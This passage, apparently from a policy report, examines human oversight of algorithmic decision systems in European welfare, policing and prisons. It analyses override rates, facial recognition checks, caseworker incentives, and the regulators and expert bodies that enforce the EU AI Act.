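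In 2025 the government introduced VioGén 2 together with a new police protocol. The new version no longer classes anyone as being at "no risk" and requires more detailed input from police, according to StopVAW's *Spain* (2025). The Spanish government (2025) says the system also automatically notifies the police and other institutions that use it of developments in open cases. Removing the "no risk" level addresses an old objection from some victims' organisations, which considered even a low score absurd because an abuser may take a report to the police as a challenge. Officers also no longer have to recognise and override a misleading "no risk" result.

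Requiring more detailed input makes the score depend more on how well the officer interviews. The Spanish Interior Ministry lists seminars for police on the new system and protocol, including a two-day course in Valladolid that officers attended alongside regional staff who care for victims. Training the two groups together seems sensible, because staff who care for victims know things about them that a software manual omits. The notices record that the courses took place but give no evidence that officers now complete the form more accurately.

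### What a low override rate can mean

Polish advisers changed fewer than 4% of profiles and Spanish officers about 5% of risk levels. Neither figure shows whether staff defer to the computer or the computer is usually right. The override rate, R, depends on the share of outputs that are wrong, p, as well as on the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

R = pH + (1 − p)F

An agency usually knows R but not the other three. In this invented example, three agencies each process 1,000 outputs, and staff in each override 40.

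| | Wrong outputs | H | F | Wrong outputs corrected | Sound outputs changed | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 40 | 1.00 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency B | 300 | 0.13 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 260 |
| Agency C | 40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 4 | 36 | 72 |

All three agencies would report an override rate of 4%. Agency A has good software and perfect overseers. Agency B has bad software, and its overseers are always right when they object but miss 87% of the errors. Agency C's software is as good as Agency A's, but its overseers increase the number of wrong decisions, which would have been only 40 if they had accepted every output.

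The override rate does cap the share of outputs that staff can have corrected through overrides. If staff override 4% of outputs and an independent review finds that 30% were wrong, at least 26% of all outputs were wrong and not overridden. The Polish researchers' criticism of the formula makes it unlikely that the job centres resembled Agency A, but nobody has counted the wrong profiles, and doing so would be hard with a legal standard as vague as "appropriate" help.

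Workarounds make the override rate even harder to interpret. When an adviser changed an answer to get the profile she wanted, the system recorded agreement, although she had exercised oversight or possibly shown favouritism. A low override rate can therefore hide a good deal of human judgement. It can also be compatible with sound oversight if someone else, such as a unit that reviews samples of cases, catches the errors that front-line staff miss.

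In VioGén, even what happens later may not show whether a score was right. If a woman classed as high-risk gets protection and nobody attacks her, the score may have been too high, or the protection may have worked. The Eticas Foundation argues that if someone attacks a woman classed as low-risk, those responsible for the system cannot know whether it malfunctioned or worked as designed. Even an accurate system would give low scores to some women who are later attacked, because a low score still leaves some chance of an attack.

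An agency can learn more by having experienced colleagues decide a random sample of the cases in which staff accepted the output, without seeing the score. If they find no errors in 60 files, a modest workload for a large agency, the error rate among accepted outputs is probably below 5%. Logging the answers that staff change before they accept a recommendation would also help, since the Polish advisers expressed their disagreement by changing answers.

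Written reasons for overrides are also useful, but they need checking. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of child-welfare workers discussing whether to intervene in families. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When they departed from a score, they explained that the algorithm put too much emphasis on historical data and particular risk factors. The paper describes this as rationalising the difference. The workers' criticism may still have been right in some cases, but identifying those cases would require reading the families' files. If workers ignore middling scores, a decision that agrees with one doesn't show that they relied on the algorithm.

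### Police checks of facial recognition matches

On 30 September 2026, FRA published a study of how police use remote biometric identification, most commonly facial recognition. It combined legal analysis, interviews with police and other experts, observation of police work and a public survey, according to FRA's *Publications and Data*. The interviewees also included technology suppliers, data protection authorities and ombudsmen's offices. Sánchez Solís, a correspondent for the news agency EFE, names seven countries: France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands. The trade-press article *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, in Biometric Update, lists case studies from all of these except Ireland.

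FRA warns that false matches can lead to unjustified police checks and false accusations. Women, children, older people and members of ethnic minorities are more likely to be matched inaccurately if the system is poorly designed or operated. The person who checks the match may be the last one able to prevent a wrongful stop, so the AI Act generally requires two trained people to verify it.

FRA calls for independent oversight and fundamental rights impact assessments before police start using such a system. Some member states had not yet set up the necessary rules and supervisory authorities, and existing safeguards varied between countries. It was also often unclear which techniques police were using, and a regulator cannot inspect how matches are checked in a system it does not know about. David Reichel, who co-wrote the report, told EFE that secrecy is sometimes justified, for example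 in particular operations.

FRA also observed how quickly exceptional measures can start to feel routine. Officers who use a system every day may stop noticing what is unusual about it, which is a reason to have people outside the police unit review its matches. Of about 1,000 people FRA surveyed at events and in public places, 37% feared that the data might be used for unauthorised purposes, and 29% said they might stay away from a demonstration if they knew the technology was in use.

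An Italian decree that came into force around the time of FRA's report requires constant human oversight of high-risk systems by personnel trained in the technology, to prevent security risks and infringements of privacy and fundamental rights. This stated purpose refers to rights more directly than the wording of Article 26 of the AI Act does. However, the decree describes only training in how to use the technology, and an officer can understand match scores well without knowing what a match legally allows him to do.

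The best figures on that point come from the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on retrospective facial recognition, in which police compare an existing image, such as a still from a security camera, with a database of faces. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes the inspection and a related government survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

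Inspectors also found that investigators sometimes acted on a possible match without corroborating it. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says some officers treated the scores as entirely accurate. British police make more than 300,000 of these searches a year, so even rare failures to corroborate could affect many people.

The survey covered 13% of eligible users, who may know more or less than the rest. It also does not show that the officers who misunderstood the rule were the ones who failed to corroborate matches. The survey is still unusual in measuring whether overseers know a particular domain rule. The rule, that a match is a lead to investigate and does not prove who someone is, can be taught in a few minutes.

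Part of the problem was that most of the guidance and courses were for the operators who run database searches, rather than the investigators who request them and act on the results. Less experienced investigators were more likely to request searches. Even an operator who fully understands the system cannot stop an investigator in another office from treating a result as proof.

Weaknesses among supervisors make these problems worse. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, audited five police forces and found inconsistent compliance, although the forces had generally documented a lawful basis for using the technology (*Facial recognition in policing*). FRA's *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (2026) reports on a study of all EU member states, which found that police, prosecutors and data protection authorities all needed clearer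 guidance, more training and more resources to apply data protection rules. If regulators' staff are unsure of the rules, they will struggle to notice when officers misunderstand them.

### Which obstacles training can remove

Training can help staff who do not know a rule or do not recognise an error. The British officers who treated a match as evidence did not know that it wasn't. A Spanish officer who accepts a frightened woman's "no" at face value lacks interviewing skill, which probably takes longer to acquire than a fact and needs practice with realistic interviews.

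*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare (2023)* describes caseworkers who had to do extra "repair work" on top of their ordinary cases to restore procedures and decisions that algorithms had disrupted. Good training could add to this work, because staff who recognise more errors have more to correct. The AUTO-WELF (2025) project, which studied welfare automation in eight European countries, likewise found caseworkers adapting to new systems while their organisations changed what they demanded of them. If an agency trains staff to question scores but keeps the same daily quota, they have more work to do in the same hours.

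In the child-welfare study, one simple tool led to better outcomes. It was built around the caseworkers' own decisions and an understanding of how trauma affects families. The agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly, so its success cannot be attributed to what staff knew.

Fear of blame can change what caseworkers do even when nobody asks them to accept or override a prediction. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a field experiment in public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. A program predicted how long each new jobseeker would be out of work, so that caseworkers could give early support to those at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers first recorded their own estimate, then saw the program's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases. The sample covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers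 from October 2013 to February 2014, just after the caseworkers were trained.

The caseworkers learned from the predictions but gave more attention to people with good prospects, the opposite of what the programme's designers intended. Jobseekers predicted to have short spells of unemployment were significantly more likely to get a second meeting within a month, and they left unemployment sooner than similar people whose predictions the caseworkers had not seen. The effect was largest where the caseworker also expected a short spell.

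Arni and Körtner attribute this to what a supervisor can infer about a caseworker. Without a prediction, the supervisor cannot tell whether a long spell of unemployment is due to a difficult case or a lazy caseworker. If the program predicted three months and the person is still unemployed after six, the caseworker looks responsible. She therefore puts extra effort into cases where the predicted date is demanding but she thinks she can meet it. She has less reason to hurry with someone predicted to be unemployed for a year, because that case poses less risk to her reputation.

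This account fits the way Swiss offices worked. Most supervisors checked performance figures at least monthly, and 57% of caseworkers had no formal targets but discussed their figures with a supervisor. But Arni and Körtner inferred the fear of blame from a mathematical model that matches the results, rather than measuring it directly. The experiment also had no untrained group, so it cannot show the effect of the September course. Still, trained caseworkers who understood the predictions used them in a way that defeated their purpose, and teaching caseworkers the aims of the system would not change what their supervisors checked each month.

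Staff may also lack real power to intervene. In *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a report on AI in American public benefits, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub write that an overseer should have "actual power to intercede" in a system's operations and decisions. Polish advisers formally had that power, but it was of little use in an office where the manager forbade overrides, and it never let them change the formula.

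These obstacles call for different remedies, so an agency should find out which one it faces before it buys training. It could run a test with planted errors, giving staff plenty of time and promising that no manager will see individual results. If staff miss the errors, they probably need training. If they catch the errors in the test but let similar ones through in their daily work, the agency should look at its quotas, its managers and what happens to people who override the system.

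## Case reports on specialised supervisory units

The advisers in Polish job centres could not have learned from individual files that ministry officials had fixed the share of people in each profile. Researchers with statistical training found the formula's faults by studying the ministry's documents. An institution can try to keep such skills in-house by setting up a specialised unit. The best-documented units work in or alongside regulators, where a small team may deal with systems from hundreds of organisations.

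### How a unit builds expertise

How much a unit learns depends partly on how many cases it handles. Suppose that one inspection in 50 would reveal a particular fault, such as a fraud score that treats lawful but irregular earnings as suspicious. An official who carries out five inspections a year has about a 10% chance of meeting this fault in a year. A unit that carries out 100 has an 87% chance of meeting it at least once and a 60% chance of meeting it at least twice. The second case should go faster if whoever handled the first kept a record, because staff will then know which documents to ask for.

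A mixed team can interpret findings that would puzzle any one of its members. A data scientist may discover that a benefits agency's algorithm gives higher fraud scores to people of one nationality. A benefits specialist may know that many of them do seasonal work and that the rules allow their earnings to vary. A lawyer can then ask whether the agency can justify using a measure that disadvantages them. The unit can later use the case as a training exercise for caseworkers, or for inspectors who seldom see such algorithms.

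Staff in a supervisory unit who spend their days on software and the AI Act may not notice that parliament has changed the benefits rule on earnings. A former caseworker who joins the unit knows benefits law well at first, but less well each year unless she keeps going back to the field. Her old colleagues may also check less carefully if they assume the unit will catch their mistakes.

A unit's expertise depends on what its cases have in common. A unit that examines scoring programs in benefits, student finance and taxation will see the same statistical mistakes repeatedly, under three different bodies of law. A unit inside a benefits regulator will learn one body of law very well but may see only two or three programs. Spain's police teams for violence against women also specialise by subject.

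### The Dutch algorithm department

The Netherlands chose a unit that works across fields. In December 2021, the parties forming a new government promised a supervisor to check algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, according to a minister's letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2022). The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, which had campaigned for such a supervisor, welcomed the plan but had misgivings about the data protection authority, which was to do the work (EDRi, *The secret services’ reign of confusion, rogue mayors, racist tech*, 2023).

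The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opened its Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight (DCA, its Dutch initials) in January 2023. A later letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), sets out the department's three tasks: identifying risks that cut across sectors, strengthening cooperation between regulators, and developing shared explanations of the rules. Regulators keep their existing enforcement powers, so the consumer regulator can act against an algorithm that misleads shoppers, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens can use its privacy powers to halt unlawful data processing or impose a fine.

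The department's budget was €1 million in 2023, and the government planned to raise it in steps to €3.6 million a year from 2026. Assuming each employee costs €120,000 a year including overheads, the larger budget would pay for 30 people. In May 2023 the ministry consulted 36 experts from universities, regulators, companies and campaign groups. They advised the department to stick to its existing goals, partly because these were already ambitious for its budget.

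In its first year the DCA surveyed other regulators about algorithmic risks, advised ministries on the AI Act and began a twice-yearly public report. It then planned to map the places where people can complain about algorithms. Experts had warned that adding another complaints desk might create too many. It is also not always clear at first whether a problem involves an algorithm. A mother whose benefit stops, for example, will probably complain about the benefit, and the DCA will hear about the program behind the decision only if whoever takes her complaint recognises that a program was involved and passes the case on.

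The sixth report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), focuses on hiring. It describes computer games that employers use to filter applicants, and an online assessment that gives the employer more detailed results than the applicant. An applicant who cannot see those results can hardly challenge them. The department thus connects a design choice to a right. Most of the people FRA interviewed made such connections only for privacy and discrimination. The department found little public information on which hiring systems are available and who uses them, so it could not measure how many applicants this problem affects.

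The report also rates nine aspects of how well the country controls AI. The DCA judged progress insufficient on four of them, up from two in the previous edition. The four include the legal framework and powers for supervision, and learning from incidents. Incidents often stay hidden, and organisations learn too little from them. This also limits the DCA's own expertise, because it cannot record failures that nobody reports. The ratings are the DCA's own judgement, and the same report asks the government to invest in regulators' capacity.

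The authority's best-known recent work on algorithms is its supervision of the tax administration. It has supervised the administration more intensively since April 2024 under a standing arrangement, with projects set out in an annual plan, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toezicht AP* (2026). In August 2025 it requested a plan on the selection tools, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). This repeated contact should teach staff a good deal about tax rules as well as software. But the authority did this work under its ordinary privacy powers, which the DCA's tasks supplement, so the work is not evidence of what the DCA achieves.

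### Units in France, Seville and Spain

France's PEReN is a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. It builds tools and carries out analyses for other authorities, including the competition and data protection regulators, but does not supervise anyone itself. The government created it in August 2020, and in its early years it had about 20 staff, mostly data scientists. In 2025 PEReN joined the data protection regulator, the national cybersecurity agency and the research institute Inria in the PANAME project, which develops tests of whether someone could extract personal data from an AI model.

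This arrangement lets several regulators use skills that few of them could afford alone. The regulator that asked for help still makes the decision, so PEReN's data scientists do not need to know the rules of every field. But the regulator's staff have to ask the right question. If they ask only whether a program predicts fraud accurately, they may get a sound answer without learning that the program relies on information the agency has no right to use.

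The European Commission set up a similar team, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), in Seville in April 2023. ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the research service behind the hiring and lending experiment. Its data scientists, social scientists and legal experts help the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Their work includes technical analysis of recommender systems, the programs that choose what each user sees. A method for checking whether such a program treats groups differently might also work on a benefits program, but knowledge of the rules on illegal content would be of little use there.

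AESIA, the Spanish agency whose guide recommends planting errors to test staff, is also a regulator. The government approved its statute in August 2023, and the agency began work in A Coruña in 2024. A draft law would have it enforce most of the AI Act's bans, the transparency duties and the rules for high-risk systems in the first five points of Annex III, according to *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS. Those points include education, employment and public benefits. Policing comes under the sixth point, so a different authority would presumably oversee VioGén.

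The pilot scheme behind AESIA's guides let the agency learn about high-risk systems before the rules for them applied. But companies that volunteer are probably more careful than average, and inspectors also need experience with organisations that do not want to be inspected.

### Testing whether a unit helps

Accounts of these units are good evidence of their tasks, budgets and publications. They do not compare regulators that have a unit with similar regulators without one, so nobody knows how many unlawful systems the units have found that ordinary staff would have missed. Even a thorough evaluation of one institution would have trouble isolating one department's effect. Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot evaluated the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens as a whole, and the government responded to their evaluation in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en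 Veiligheid* (2025).

Researchers could use a method from the experiments on overseers and send the same invented case, with documents and test data, to regulators with and without a specialised unit. The case might contain a misapplied benefits rule, a difference in scores between nationalities, and some features that look suspicious but are lawful. Counting what each regulator found and what it wrongly objected to would show whether units are better at recognising problems. Regulators with units may also have more money and better staff in general, so testing the same regulator before and after it sets up a unit would be better still. Many countries are only now building their AI supervision, so this is a good time to begin.

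### One authority or several

Countries again face the choice between specialising in the technology and specialising in the field when they decide who should enforce the AI Act. The Dutch government published a draft law on 20 April 2026 that would divide the work among eight existing regulators rather than create a new body, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Two of them, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure, would coordinate the others. Judicial officials would supervise certain systems used in the courts.

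The best argument for this model is that the harm an AI system does depends on where an organisation uses it. An official at the central bank who examines a credit model already knows the lending rules, has the bank's earlier reports and can deal with a faulty model as part of ordinary supervision. A separate AI authority would have to learn all this, and might approve a system that financial law forbids. CMS goes further and argues that regulating banks now requires regulating their use of AI.

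A single authority, however, can detect a fault that affects several sectors. Suppose one company sells the same fraud-detection program to a benefits agency, a tax office and an insurer. One authority could find the fault in the first case and look for it in the other two, while three regulators might each see an isolated error or reach different conclusions about the same software. A central authority also makes better use of scarce staff. If a country has 24 people who can test an AI system and assigns three to each of eight regulators, none of the teams is likely to include a specialist in discrimination testing.

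In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the economist Joel Christoph (2026) points out that the Commission itself enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Christoph argues that this avoids the fragmentation that slowed enforcement of the GDPR, where 27 national authorities had unequal resources and applied the law inconsistently.

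The Dutch draft would involve many regulators but centralise much of the supervision in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which would oversee the banned practices and most of the high-risk uses in Annex III. Those uses would apparently include hiring tools, although the country has a labour inspectorate, and benefits programs such as the one in the hypothetical agency. Financial regulators would supervise AI in finance, and the health, food and product safety, transport and labour inspectorates would each supervise AI in certain products.

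For those uses, the main argument for sectoral supervision does not apply. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens knows a great deal about privacy and discrimination, but benefits law is not its field. It would have to get that knowledge from others, which it could do through the cooperation protocols that the draft requires the AI regulators to sign. These cover sharing information, coordinating supervision and interpreting the Act consistently. The regulators are also expected to work closely with existing supervisors in each field. With a protocol in place, an analyst would have someone to call about the rule on part-time earnings, but that person might not have time to help.

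The authority would also have to keep its AI supervision separate from its other work, including GDPR enforcement. This should stop privacy complaints from taking up the AI staff's time, but it might put the people who have spent years examining the tax administration's selection tools in a different part of the organisation from those who inspect the benefits agency. Oddly, the separation would also mean that in many cases the authority had to send document requests to itself. As the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens is an Article 77 body, and since July 2026 such bodies have had to request documents through the market surveillance authority.

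Factors other than expertise also influence these choices. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* compared the plans of 14 member states in July 2025 and found that most relied on existing institutions and divided market surveillance among several of them. In France, the decision reportedly took months because it was difficult to divide powers between authorities.

The countries' main contact points for the Act also specialise in very different fields. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists a cybersecurity agency in Italy, a consumer protection centre in Latvia, a communications regulator in Lithuania and, subject to a final decision, the data protection commission in Luxembourg. A contact point need not investigate every complaint itself, but if it does, a complaint about a hiring tool could be handled by a security engineer in Italy or a privacy lawyer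 in Luxembourg, depending on where it was filed.

Neither model has a record of enforcing the duties for high-risk systems, because most of those duties do not apply until December 2027. For benefits, hiring and policing, the most promising arrangement is probably a shared technical team whose members work on each case with someone who knows the field's current rules. This would combine the advantages of PEReN with those of a sectoral regulator, but it would be slow and would depend on employers being able to spare their field specialists.

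### Counting authorities and staff

CMS counts about 2,000 market surveillance authorities in the EU and 208 Article 77 bodies. Both figures make capacity look greater than it is. The first includes regulators for 38 categories of products, from toys to lifts, which acquire a role when those products contain AI. The Greek recycling agency and Madeira's regional economic inspectorate are among them. Each authority could in principle demand a system's source code if the Act's conditions are met, but CMS doubts that most would understand it.

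Belgium, Germany and Spain each have 20 Article 77 bodies, while Hungary and Latvia have one each. Having more bodies does not necessarily mean having more expertise in rights. Of the six Dutch bodies, only the human rights institute and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens are rights regulators in the ordinary sense. The other four are senior judicial officials and the management boards of two tribunals.

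The many authorities involved may also interpret the Act differently. If one country's regulator takes action against a system and another objects, the European Commission can review the measure and decide whether it was justified. This helps with open disputes but not with faults that a regulator has failed to notice, because then there is no measure to review.

The Commission established the AI Office in January 2024. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission official in July 2026, the office had 145 staff in six teams. Of these, 38 were in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Press reports on enforcement often give a much smaller figure of about 36, which counts only the officials in the office who deal with general-purpose models.

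*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the figure of 36 for the "evaluation unit". This is almost certainly the AI safety team, for which tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives 37. The team checks how developers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Soares also quotes a campaigner's estimate that "about 35" people work on enforcement, but the estimate does not specify which teams it covers. Together the safety and compliance teams had about 70 people, and the Commission expected to add roughly 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

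None of these officials would normally inspect the benefits agency, because national authorities supervise programs like the one it uses. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also supplies the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms. Its staffing therefore matters to caseworkers mainly if their employer buys an assistant directly from a model developer.

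The AI Office is still an informative example of a new unit recruiting expertise. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the responsible commissioner told the European Parliament that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. These backgrounds suit much of the team's work, but model developers must also address risks to fundamental rights. The team had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The official who then took over had a doctorate in neuroscience and experience in telecommunications policy, but no direct experience in AI safety.

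The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within a month of its enforcement powers taking effect. Some concerned the safety and security of models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. A small unit can evidently start work quickly, but it is harder to tell whether it can judge the answers. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030, about four times the present size of the safety team.

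The resources of data protection authorities are a better guide for the regulators likely to supervise benefits or hiring systems. FRA interviewed staff of these authorities in all 27 member states for *GDPR in Practice*, which it published in June 2024. Many authorities did not have enough people, money or technical expertise, and the number of complaints left them little time for investigations on their own initiative. The interviewees had an interest in asking for more money, and budgets may have changed since. But the interviews took place before the AI Act gave any of these authorities new work.

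The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has a specialised department but described the same problem in its annual report for 2024. It wrote that complaints had waited too long, that it had started too few investigations of its own and that it had lacked capacity for guidance and supervision on algorithms and AI. In 2025 it received more than 13,500 complaints and tips, 75% more than the year before, according to DutchNews' *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026). Most were about ordinary matters, such as a company refusing to delete someone's data. A regulator has to answer such complaints, but they seldom lead it to a program that scores one nationality higher than another. It usually has to start its own investigation to find one.

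FRA concluded from its 2025 interviews with providers and deployers that organisations' assessments of their own systems work only if they are backed by independent bodies with enough resources and expertise in fundamental rights. It called on the EU and its member states to give those bodies funding, staff and technical support. The interviews support this conclusion. Nobody from the organisations handling public benefits named the right to social security, so an agency like theirs could easily leave it out of its impact assessment. A regulator staffed only by engineers might well accept that assessment as complete.

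## Case reports on expertise from civil society and academia

An agency or regulator that lacks a skill can also turn to university researchers, campaign groups, trade unions and the people a system affects, who may know things that permanent staff do not. These outsiders can also argue that a system should not exist, which is hard for an employee whose manager decided to buy it.

RisCanvi is a good example of what outside assessments can find. Catalan prisons have used the system since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Staff, including psychologists and social workers, collect information about each prisoner, and an algorithm turns it into risk levels that inform decisions on leave, transfers and parole. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), a report for a Spanish consumer federation, summarises several outside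 assessments of the system.

These assessments found that RisCanvi was poorly calibrated. A risk tool is well calibrated if, among people it rates at 30% risk, about 30% reoffend. RisCanvi tended to overestimate risk and produced many false positives. It also gave harsher ratings to prisoners who were very poor or had mental health problems or addictions. A parole officer could not have discovered this from her own files, because one prisoner's later conduct doesn't show whether his score was too high. The researchers compared many prisoners, although their samples were limited.

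Journalists found that the authorities had not told prisoners about the RisCanvi assessment or its consequences, and defence lawyers had seen how much weight judges gave the score. RisCanvi fits the description of the unnamed prison system in FRA's 2025 study, whose deployer said that audits had found no bias. But researchers at the University of Barcelona had helped to develop RisCanvi, so academics are not necessarily independent critics.

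The people who assessed RisCanvi from outside mostly chose for themselves what to examine. Official channels for outside expertise give people less freedom but sometimes better access:

| Channel | Who takes part, and who chooses them | For how long | What they may see | Whether anyone must act on their advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's Scientific Panel | 60 experts chosen by the European Commission | Two years, renewable | Model developers' documents, if the AI Office agrees | The AI Office must consider an alert but may close it |
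| AI Act's Advisory Forum | 174 members chosen by the Commission | Two years, renewable once | No special access | No |
| European Data Protection Board's pool | Experts whom the board picks from a list | One project at a time | Evidence in a case, under a regulator's direction | The regulator decides |
| Canada's peer review | One or more experts chosen by the department that wants the system | One review before launch | System documents, and the model and data where possible | The department may refuse but should explain why |
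| Platform Work Directive | An expert chosen by workers' representatives | One consultation at a time | What the company gives the representatives | Not on the expert's opinion itself |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Anyone the deployer invites | No set period | Whatever the deployer shares | No |

### The AI Act's two advisory bodies

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members of the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum on 1 June. Most of the panel's members work at universities. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the selection of panel members should include, "as appropriate", expertise in fundamental rights, equality and the fields where organisations use AI.

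For its scientific panel, the European Commission looked mainly for people who understand general-purpose models, because the rules on those models were taking effect at the time. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) accepted expertise in discrimination and fundamental rights, but only in connection with such models, and it did not require knowledge of benefits law or criminal procedure. The Commission reports that in October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models and on AI that improves itself, which are serious subjects but have little to do with unemployment claims.

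The panel could still help a regulator inspect the benefits agency. A market surveillance authority can ask for support if it explains the need. The AI Office decides within two weeks, taking the panel's capacity into account. If the Office agrees, the Commission appoints one expert to lead the task and two to contribute. Three specialists in bias testing could be very useful to a small regulator, but they would still need someone to explain the rule on part-time earnings.

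A majority of the panel's members can, on their own initiative, send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous general-purpose model. The alert can lead to information requests, tests of the model or stricter duties for its developer, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The AI Office may also close the alert without acting. The expert leading a task needs the support of a third of the members to request a developer's documents, and the AI Office can still refuse the request.

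Experts on AI models have often worked for the companies that make them, which creates a risk of conflicts of interest. Panel members may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider during their term. They must also declare relevant interests from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations. These rules do not exclude someone who left an AI company shortly before applying. Excluding everyone with industry experience would reduce the risk of conflicts further, but the panel would lose much of its knowledge of how developers work.

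The Advisory Forum has a broader membership but less power. The European Commission selected its members from more than 700 applications and gave permanent seats to FRA and four other bodies. The forum gives opinions when the Commission or the European Artificial Intelligence Board asks for them.

ECNL, a civil-liberties group with a member on the EU AI Act Advisory Forum, counts 36 organisations registered as non-profits among the forum's 174 members. Its *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) also criticises the Commission for taking nine months after applications closed to choose the members. Because of the delay, the forum missed the debate on the July 2026 amendment and early work on guidelines for high-risk systems, probably its best chances so far to influence the rules for benefits and hiring systems.

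The AI Act Advisory Forum elected its co-chairs in November 2026. One works for the digital-rights group CDT Europe and the other for Starkdata, a company that sells predictive analytics. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members then discussed either AI companions or AI agents, topics on which the AI Office wanted advice. The forum would probably give an opinion on training caseworkers only after someone asked for one.

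Members of the forum work without pay, as the civil-society project CADE notes in *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025). A company can treat the time as a business expense, but a small association of benefit claimants may have nobody to send. The Commission could pay members a fixed amount that did not depend on what they said. This would protect their independence just as well as not paying them, because criticising the Commission would not affect their payment. The Scientific Panel already pays experts for tasks that the AI Office requests.

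### Experts for hire and the courses they write

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, hires outsiders for particular projects. More than 600 people joined its first list of experts, according to the EDPB's *Support Pool of Experts (SPE) Programme*, but only 20 experts had worked on the 22 projects launched since July 2022. For each project, the board writes a description of the work and contacts the most qualified candidate first.

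A new list of experts opened in November 2025 and lasts for five years. The EDPB's *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2025) offers them up to €450 a day plus travel costs. They can gather evidence and take part in inspections under a regulator's direction. The call lists employment, health and human rights law among its fields of expertise, but not social security or asylum law, so a benefits specialist would have to qualify under another heading.

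Some of the pool's work is public, including a project on AI auditing by Gemma Galdon Clavell, who founded the Eticas Foundation. Regulators' staff can therefore learn about audits from someone whose organisation examined VioGén from outside. The EDPB also runs a yearly "bootcamp" for regulators' enforcement staff, where outside experts have taught. The first three bootcamps covered tools for auditing websites, mobile apps and AI.

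At the request of the Greek data protection authority, two experts from the pool wrote training courses on AI. EDPB's *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection* describes Marco Almada's legal course for data protection officers, who advise organisations on privacy law. The course begins with basic concepts, follows the risks from the decision to adopt an AI tool until the organisation stops using it, and then covers selected topics in depth. The technical course, EDPB's *Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data*, is for cybersecurity staff and for developers and deployers of AI.

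The legal course is now an online textbook that takes about 15 hours to study. Almada (2026), in *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection*, presents it as a living document, and the EDPB planned a pilot in which outsiders could suggest changes. This is a sensible way to keep the course up to date, given how often the AI Act has changed.

However, the course was not designed for caseworkers. Its case studies mainly cover data protection law, the AI Act and related EU rules. The agency's data protection officer could learn from it when the agency may use an applicant's financial data, but not whether irregular earnings affect the applicant's benefit. The caseworker needs to know both. The agency could add its own module on benefits law, perhaps with case files in which the program's score conflicts with the rules.

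### Peer review in Canada

In Canada, a federal department must get a peer review before it launches an automated decision system at impact level two or above. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience. Under the guide, departments should give them extensive material, including source code, results of bias tests, and the training and instructions that employees receive. At level four, at least two experts must write independent reports.

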